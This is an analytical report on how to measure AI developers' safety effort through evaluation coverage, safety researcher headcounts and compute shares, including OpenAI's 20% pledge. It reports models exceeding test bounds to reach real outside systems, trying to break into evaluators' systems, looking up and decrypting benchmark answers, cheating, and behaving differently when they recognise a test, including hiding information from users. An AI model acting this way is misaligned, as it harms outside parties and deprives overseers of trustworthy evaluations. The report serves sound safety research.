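The simplest denominator is a company's own written list of risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has such a list for misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post that explains the report, counts eight pathways to catastrophe, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, hiding backdoors in code to help later models, and copying itself to outside computers.

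Outsiders can count the entries on a published list, but the total depends on how the company groups them. The forum post sorts the eight pathways into four pairs. If a company had tests for five of the eight, with at least one in every pair, it could report coverage of 63% by pathway or 100% by pair. The forum post counts three threat models, the broadest categories in Anthropic's report, while a cybersecurity blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts four, apparently by splitting chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones.

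Full coverage of a list of risks also leaves out any that nobody listed. Anthropic claims its threat modelling is sufficient. The forum post describes this argument as unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways and came up with these eight.

Known failure types, the ways models have already misbehaved, are a less arbitrary denominator but harder to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute set for Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. These actions could count as one failure type or several, depending on how narrowly the types are defined. The number of known types also grows as researchers learn more. If a company tests for 40 of 50 known types,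 its coverage is 80%. If researchers then discover 30 more, its coverage falls to 50% even though it still runs the same tests.

The situations that arise when a model is in use matter most, but nobody can list every combination of user, task, tools and documents, and customers create new ones after release. Companies can have trouble listing even their own tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth in another set of transcripts, from evaluations with internet access, that the scan had missed.

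Released models are much easier to count. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists all Claude models by release date. UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, and dividing that number by the number of frontier systems released over the same period would give a coverage figure. The result would depend on how variants are counted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products with the same underlying model and different safeguards, which could count as one release or two. A count of releases also omits models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic's most capable model was in use only internally on 15 July 2026, the cut-off date for its August report.

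| Denominator | Can outsiders count it? | How coverage could rise without more testing |
|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | Yes, if the company publishes the list | The company merges or drops entries |
| Known failure types | No, because nobody has an agreed catalogue | The company treats similar failures as one type |
| Situations met in use | No | The company describes situations more broadly |
| Models released | Yes, with a rule for variants | The company keeps an untested model for internal use |

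### What clean tests can rule out

Although nobody can count the situations a model will meet, a developer can sample them. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and the developer tests it on n requests drawn at random from the same mix. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

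For large n the answer is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures allowed in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A developer who finds no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore conclude very little about rare failures.

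The bound also requires the tests to be independent, which they often aren't. If a developer runs 100 scenarios 30 times each, it has 3,000 results, but a model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. In the worst case the developer has learned only as much as it would from 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%.

Small samples are enough to detect common failures. If Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of runs, as in UK AISI's exercise, 15 runs would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The three incidents in Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts were far rarer. If each occurred in a single transcript, someone who read 3,000 transcripts at random would have had a 94% chance of missing all three.

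### Forecasting failures before they happen

Jones and colleagues learn more from tests that a model passes by estimating each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. An ordinary test records one response per query, so a query that would produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts usually looks the same as one that never would. Developers can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many responses or, when the behaviour is a particular wording, by calculating the probability that the model produces it.

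They then look at the most dangerous queries in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums, suggests that in many cases

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k log n

where c and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set and extend it to larger values of n.

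Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the most dangerous 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, for queries that are ten times rarer. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 10^−2.7, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or one in 60. The developer may therefore see no failures in its 1,000 tests and still have good reason to expect one soon after release.

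Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings tested, it was within that range 72% of the time. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that modelled the whole distribution instead of its extreme end.

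Researchers also tested the forecasting method on misaligned choices. They gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how many sets would lead to a misaligned choice were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the simpler method. A factor of 11 is a large error, but a developer could still tell from the forecast whether to expect a handful of failures or thousands. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does as an agent.

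This only partly solves the problem of scale. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their evaluation set, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests requires six. They expect the method to extend that far but lacked the resources to check. Their tests and simulated deployments also drew on the same kinds of query, so the forecasts do not account for attackers who adapt or customers who find new uses. The method also cannot find unknown types of failure, because a developer has to name a behaviour before estimating how often it occurs.

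### What companies test, and for how long

In a system card, a developer describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, hacking, harmful requests, and the model's safety as an agent, among other areas. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card for Anthropic's November release. The alignment tests in that card include reward hacking, impossible tasks, escapes from restricted computing environments, and honesty.

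These lists show the range of tests, but a reader often can't tell how thorough a test was or what result would have changed the company's plans. In a biology exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants the company to make clear how high the numbers would have had to be to cross it.

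The clearest figures on duration come from outside evaluators. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days and ran a small number of its own tests. Its assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Coverage was very wide if measured by the number of benchmarks, but METR had not run most of them.

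Evaluators also have to work with unfinished models. METR's (2026) observations of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, 47 days before the release, and concern an early version. Testing an early version is useful because the developer can still fix what the testers find, but later training could change the model's behaviour.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether testing periods are getting shorter. METR's 10 days apply to one evaluator and one model. To show a trend, companies would have to publish comparable dates for every release. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments. This makes less testing more likely but does not show that it has happened. A shorter period would also not necessarily mean less testing, since automated red-teaming can be much faster than a bug bounty.

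The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asks experts to grade companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and the other six companies D+ or lower. Six of the eight companies that were also in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had a higher risk assessment grade in that edition. These six companies may have tested less since then, or the experts may have raised their standards as models became more dangerous. The index also changed from 35 indicators to 37 between editions, so even Anthropic's nearly identical overall scores of 2.67 and 2.66 are not strictly comparable.

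Results from two model generations are most comparable when a company runs the same test on both models under the same conditions. Anthropic did this for many of its tests of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. These changes are more informative than a count of topics tested, which would have been the same for both models. However, a better safety score may partly reflect greater general capability.

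### Why the same tests measure less over time

Tests saturate when models do so well on them that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do because it had too few hard tasks. According to the cybersecurity blogger, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated AI research as low in its August report, but with noticeably less conviction because its best task-based tests had saturated.

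A company that ran the same saturated test suite on every new model would report constant coverage while learning less each time. To learn as much about a more capable model, it has to write harder tests, and then it can no longer compare the results directly with earlier ones. Running the new tests on older models makes the comparison possible again, but only if the company still has those models and is willing to do the extra work.

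Tests can also leak. Once test questions appear online, they may end up in the training data of later models, which can then repeat the answers without having the skill. A model with internet access may also look up the answers during the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online essay, describes how Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web research test called BrowseComp, tried to find the benchmark's answers online and decrypt the evaluation data. Alignment tests have a similar problem if developers train a model until it passes, because the model may learn to behave well only in situations like the test.

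Cheating also makes scores less reliable. UK AISI built a monitor to detect it in capability tests, and treats the number of detected attempts as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. One hacking test was impossible to solve because the testers had set it up wrongly. The model set off a security alert when it ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems. As with Mythos 5, a test of hacking ability uncovered an alignment failure that a list of alignment tests would not have included.

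### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Mythos 5 did not always state this awareness, so counting explicit mentions would underestimate it.

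The highest figure comes from UK AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure is reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Test awareness could greatly weaken what a developer can conclude from clean tests. Suppose Mythos 5.2 passed 3,000 alignment tests, but in 96% of them it considered that it might be in a test. If it always behaved well when it considered this, only the other 120 tests would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be 3/120, or 1 in 40, instead of 1 in 1,000.

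That calculation is deliberately pessimistic, since a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an experiment that gives some idea of the real effect. Researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI models to add or remove the thought that they were being tested. Removing it raised the rate of covert actions, such as hiding information from the user, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. If awareness reduced Mythos 5.2's failures by the larger of these two proportions, 3,000 clean tests would give a bound of about 1 in 560. But the experiment used older models, and nobody knows whether the effect is similar in newer ones.

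Anthropic has measured how often awareness of being tested influences what its models do. For Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge model scored the evidence. The scores linked awareness of a test to a particular choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for this effect. The 43% isn't comparable with UK AISI's 96%, which counts cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

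*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes tests by Apollo Research, a company that checks models for deception. Apollo received one early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. A coverage table would probably still list the model as tested by an outside evaluator.

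Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need to inspect and alter a model's internal workings. With that access they can use *steering*, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs, for instance to suppress its awareness of a test. Evaluators can also monitor models in real use, where there is no test to recognise. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

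### Judging coverage as a unit

Coverage does not meet the requirement that a unit can be added up. If two companies have each covered 80% of their own lists, adding the two percentages gives a meaningless total, and the lists may overlap or share the same gaps. Even within one list, a simple percentage weights every entry equally, so a company that covers seven of eight risks gets the same score whether the one it leaves out is the worst or the least serious.

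The meaning of evaluation coverage also changes between model generations, because the lists change and the tests become less informative. Running a fixed suite on every model would allow some comparison, but mainly for failures that are still common enough to measure and that the model doesn't hide when it recognises a test.

*Public observability* is better for evaluation coverage than for labels or red-team hours, at least at the leading companies. Readers can see which topics a system card includes, even when it omits the number of independent trials or the time spent. Other companies disclose little. The Summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, while the other six companies received between D+ and D−.

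System cards usually have a separate section on alignment, which helps identify which evaluations count as alignment work. Total coverage would still be mostly tests for dangerous capabilities and misuse. UK AISI's hacking exercises show that the categories overlap, since a company could fairly count the same 43 runs as a capability test when planning them and as an alignment test after reading the results.

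Coverage, like red-team hours, has no fixed relation to safety. Unlike counts of labels or hours, the number of independent trials a model completes without failure gives a statistical upper bound on its failure rate. Ten times as many such trials lower the bound tenfold. The bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble it and the model behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness has made the second condition much harder to defend.

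## Researcher headcount

Counting the people who work on alignment is simpler than counting the labels, red-team hours or evaluations they contribute. The usual unit is the *full-time equivalent* (FTE), which is one person's full working time or the same amount of time split among several people.

Unlike a compute figure, a headcount includes people whose work needs few chips. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic estimates that safety accounts for 6% of its research compute, but cautions that this share doesn't directly measure its safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models.

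### A series that starts in 2010

Headcount has the longest public series of any candidate unit, with graphs by Stephen McAleese going back to 2010. In 2022, McAleese estimated that about 300 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and another 100 on non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

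Both estimates come from lists of organisations. For the 2025 list, McAleese searched with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and used data from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. McAleese then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made "an intuitive guess" at its FTEs. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs in total. The largest entries are the UK AI Security Institute with 50, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31.

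The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. A curve fitted to the technical headcount rises 21% a year, but growing from 300 to 600 in three years requires 26% a year. The gap is much wider for non-technical work, where the fitted curve rises roughly 30% a year but growing from 100 to 500 over the same period requires 71%. The 2025 lists include organisations that the 2022 lists left out, so part of that fivefold rise probably comes from better counting.

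The fitted curves wrongly assume that every organisation has had its present staff since it opened, so they count 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. An organisation that grew from one person to ten over a decade would show no growth. One commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI that year, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high. If the early figures are too high, the true growth rate is above 21%. Another commenter cited data suggesting that the number of capability researchers was growing by 30% to 40% a year. The number of safety researchers may have been growing more slowly than that, but McAleese's method would understate its growth in any case.

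### People missing from the list

A commenter who works on technical safety at a university objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics do safety research without calling it that, and their departments aren't on the list. McAleese agreed and added that the total would also leave out a researcher who splits the week between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods.

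Other readers were surprised by how few people McAleese listed at the large AI companies. One thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, compared with 30 on the list. McAleese had counted teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, partly by looking at the companies' research agendas and papers. This count excludes employees who work on safety some of the time, and McAleese acknowledged there could be many of them.

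Some entries are probably too high. The list counts 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of them deal with the governance of very advanced AI.

The undercounting probably matters more. One commenter noticed that the 2025 update had raised the figures for every past year, and suggested that the true current total might likewise be 50% to 100% higher than the latest figure, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. However, McAleese's new assumption about constant staffing also raised the figures for past years, so this correction may be too large.

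### Safety staff at the large companies

The uncertainty is greatest for the companies that train the most capable models. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives what she calls a rough estimate of their staffing. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined staff of more than 11,000.

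McAleese's lists give the same four companies 85 technical FTEs and 20 non-technical ones, with no entry for xAI. Olson's total is more than three times as high. The difference is largest at OpenAI, where McAleese lists 15 technical FTEs and Mentat reports about 200 safety staff. The two counts are less than a year apart, so hiring is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Olson and McAleese probably counted different jobs. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define a safety role, and that alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (the teams that deal with abuse of a product) are different kinds of work.

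An average over four companies also hides how much they differ. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people.

Even an accurate percentage would be hard to interpret over time, because it also depends on how many people a company hires for other work. Mentat mentions a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If it hired only people outside safety, the safety share would fall by almost half without anyone leaving a safety team. Job advertisements can't replace a staff count. Epoch AI warns in a study of the companies' career pages that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing, or it may be new.

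### Why the totals can't be divided

One possible measure of safety effort is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of people who build AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates how many people build AI in the United States. It trained a classifier to recognise AI development jobs, which need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. It used job advertisements to measure demand and employee profiles to estimate the size of the workforce.

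| Count | Date | Number | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese, technical | 2025 | About 600 FTEs | Technical staff at known safety organisations and teams, worldwide |
| McAleese, non-technical | 2025 | About 500 FTEs | Policy, governance and advocacy staff, worldwide |
| Olson | March 2026 | About 373 people | Full-time safety staff at four companies |
| CSET | March 2026 | About 519,000 people | People in the US who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems |

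Dividing McAleese's technical total by CSET's gives about one safety researcher for every 860 developers. However, McAleese's total covers the whole world, including a group at Peking University, while CSET's covers one country. CSET's total would also include an engineer who fine-tunes a bank's fraud detector, though that job has little to do with the risks that most people on McAleese's list study. It probably includes many safety researchers too, because training and testing models takes the same skills whatever the purpose. McAleese counted only organisations known for safety work, so the ratio compares a narrow count of safety researchers with a broad count of developers.

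Olson's 3.4% avoids some of these problems because both numbers come from the same companies. But the 11,000 include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff. If only a third of the 11,000 did technical work, including all 373 safety staff, safety staff would make up about 10% of technical staff.

A more useful ratio would compare safety researchers with all researchers at the same company on the same date. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures for companies and outside groups to track, including how researchers allocate their time. If companies recorded safety as a category, this measure would also count people who spend only part of their time on it.

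### Counting publications instead

Since companies seldom publish staff lists, some people count their research papers instead. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index. Finke used a Google model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to zero or one and fitted a curve to each company's share over time. Rounding can distort the result. If the model gave each of ten titles a 40% chance of being about safety, the expected number of safety items would be four, but the method would count none.

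OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. The fall surprised Finke, who concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023. These trends are based on little data. OpenAI's posts average only about six a year over ten years, so reclassifying one would change that year's share by roughly 17 percentage points. Finke's 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do.

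Readers of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* found that it missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment blog that Finke's program had not searched. Without those posts, nobody can tell whether Anthropic was publishing less safety research or more of it somewhere else. Finke agreed that a second version should include the blog.

A more basic objection, raised by one commenter, is that frontier companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected successful capability results to appear after six months or so, but the commenter replied that most never do, and that only non-public data could answer the question. If a company had 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and published all of the safety work and a tenth of the capability work, safety would make up 71% of its papers but 20% of its projects.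 DeepMind's papers may instead understate safety's share, because many of them cover scientific work that has nothing to do with language models.

Finke also points out that counting every item equally is a weakness, and suggests weighting papers by their number of authors. That would bring the measure closer to a headcount, but it would still omit everyone whose work the company doesn't publish.

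### When AI agents do the work

A headcount measures labour only if people do most of the work, and this became much less true at the leading companies in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An *agent-workday* is eight hours of running time for a coding agent. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, including the hours of subagents that other agents start.

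Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human working time. If an agent-workday counted as much as a human one, OpenAI's research labour would have more than doubled in under three months with no change in staff, whereas McAleese's technical field took three years to double.

Running time is a poor measure of work done. If a researcher has four agents attempt the same repair for two hours and keeps one result, those eight hours count as a full agent-workday. OpenAI found that agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the company gives a single ratio for all of them, with no separate figure for alignment.

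Researchers also use agents to very different degrees. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. An FTE count would count each of them as one person.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out another measure, the share of the company's research and development that AI performs. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, meaning that it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Leading is one level on a scale from Epoch AI, which listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI could automate each one. According to IT之家, the share Claude led was below 1% in February, and by August Claude at least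 collaborated on over 90% of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

To get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels, so Anthropic was relying on Claude to grade Claude's contribution.

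A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out that access to AI changes what work a company does, a problem that better grading wouldn't fix. If agents make experiments so easy to run that a team runs a hundred it would otherwise have skipped, AI's share of the work rises even though the people do the same work as before.

Progress also doesn't increase in proportion to labour. Redwood Research guesses, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. METR has estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half after accounting for researchers' extra compute. These estimates are about AI research in general,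 and alignment research might speed up more or less than the rest.

### Automated alignment researchers

A few experiments have tested AI agents on alignment research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one from April 2026, in which Anthropic gave nine agents an open-ended safety problem. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap the project targeted, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week.

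The agents worked the equivalent of 100 eight-hour days, and the two people worked about ten. The people therefore closed 2.3 percentage points of the gap per workday and the agents about one, so by this measure an agent-workday was worth less than half a human workday. But an agent-workday cost only $180, and nine agents running without a break would have finished in under four days. The last part of a gap may also be harder to close than the first, and nobody knows how far the people would have got with 100 workdays. The experiment could therefore support several exchange rates between agents and people.

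In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which reports a larger test at Anthropic. AI agents reduced all ten measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A conventional headcount would include only the staff who set up and supervised the agents.

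The failures in that study suited automation because the agents could measure whether a method had worked. Researchers have no such measure for deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If it judged each pair once, it got about 55 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

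Agents can therefore add a lot of labour to a well-defined alignment problem, but there is little evidence yet that they can choose which problems to work on. If a lack of good choices limits progress, the number of experienced people still matters, and adding agent-workdays to that number would hide a shortage of them.

### Headcount as a unit

FTEs are easy to add, but the sum counts a new trainee the same as a researcher with ten years' experience. Including agents also requires a rate for converting their work into FTEs, and the April experiment shows how much that rate depends on what is being compared.

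Until recently, an FTE also represented a fairly stable amount of labour. A researcher in 2025 had better tools than one in 2022, but doubling the number of researchers still roughly doubled the labour. This stability no longer holds for a team whose agents run for three times as many hours as its members work. A safety team could stay at 50 people for two years while its research capacity grows several times over.

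Outsiders can count people more easily than labels or red-team hours because researchers put their names on papers and their jobs on LinkedIn. Counting this way works best for small organisations and badly for large companies, as the estimates of 15 and about 200 for OpenAI show. Outsiders have no comparable way to count AI agents. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Even when a company gives outsiders access, the evidence may stay private. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

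A person's team is usually easier to identify than the purpose of a FLOP, but McAleese's count of 604 technical FTEs still covers more safety work than alignment alone. It includes 100 FTEs at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which McAleese classifies as evaluation organisations, and 21 at organisations working on AI security. McAleese assigns each organisation to only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, although the company also does other alignment research.

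Nobody knows how many researchers alignment needs. A reply under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives two extreme comparisons: the Apollo space programme, which took about 400,000 FTEs, and the law of universal gravitation, which took one. Even so, outsiders used to be able to conclude that a company with two or three safety researchers wasn't doing much safety research, whatever it said publicly. Now they would also need to know how many AI agents those researchers were running and what the agents were working on.

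## Safety's share of a company's compute

A company that knows how it divides its chip time between safety and other work can count the work of its AI agents, which a staff list omits, as well as its researchers' experiments. Safety's share is the compute used for safety divided by the company's total compute. This percentage covers all of the company's safety work, whereas safety fine-tuning compute covers only one part of one model's training. It also adjusts for growth. If a company keeps safety at 10% while its total compute doubles, its safety compute doubles too.

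*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor with access to a company's records could check how long its chips ran and who was using them. Agreeing on the numerator and denominator of safety's share is harder, and the best-known promise to give safety a share of compute left both almost entirely undefined.

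### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "secured to date" limit the promise to a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which has grown enormously since then.

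*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said that OpenAI never told the team doing the work how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year for four years, or 1% or 2% for each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that the company's total then doubled every year, to 800 units in the fourth. (OpenAI's projected spending on research compute nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, so this isn't far-fetched.)

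| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of OpenAI's compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year of the 2023 stock | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| 2% a year of the 2023 stock, then 14% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.8% |
| 20% a year of the 2023 stock | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 5% a year of the growing stock | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 75 | 5% |
| 20% a year of the growing stock | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

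The largest total is 15 times the smallest. OpenAI's wording rules out the last two rows, but the first three still differ by a factor of four. In all three, safety's share of the company's compute is 2.5% or less by the fourth year. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because a company can sign a contract for chips that won't arrive for years.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the 2023 stock. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests, even though its total use was far below the promised level. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. In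 May 2024, less than a year after announcing the team, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so there is good evidence of a shortage. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker, because the team existed for only about ten months. By then it was due about 4% of the 2023 stock if the promise meant 5% a year, and less than 2% if the promise left most of the compute to the fourth year. Even if the team had received exactly those amounts, it could truthfully have said that it got nothing close to 20%.

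Later in 2024, in reply to questions from US senators, OpenAI said it had promised at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years, and that this was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI described the new team as its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. However, OpenAI originally promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, which is a much narrower category than AI safety. For example, filters that stop people from misusing today's chatbots would hardly count towards the original promise, although they would count towards the later version.

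OpenAI also told the senators that it was still upholding the commitment, but that answer gave no figure for the compute used so far. The four years run until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading the company could still use most of the compute in the final months. Outsiders could have checked a promise of, say, 50 million GPU-hours on a named type of chip for superintelligence alignment, with at least 10 million each year. A company might reasonably not want to commit so precisely four years ahead, but OpenAI could at least have said which of the five rows it meant.

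### Anthropic's 6 percent

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July had gone to safety research. This figure is more useful than a pledge because it is an estimate of what the company did.

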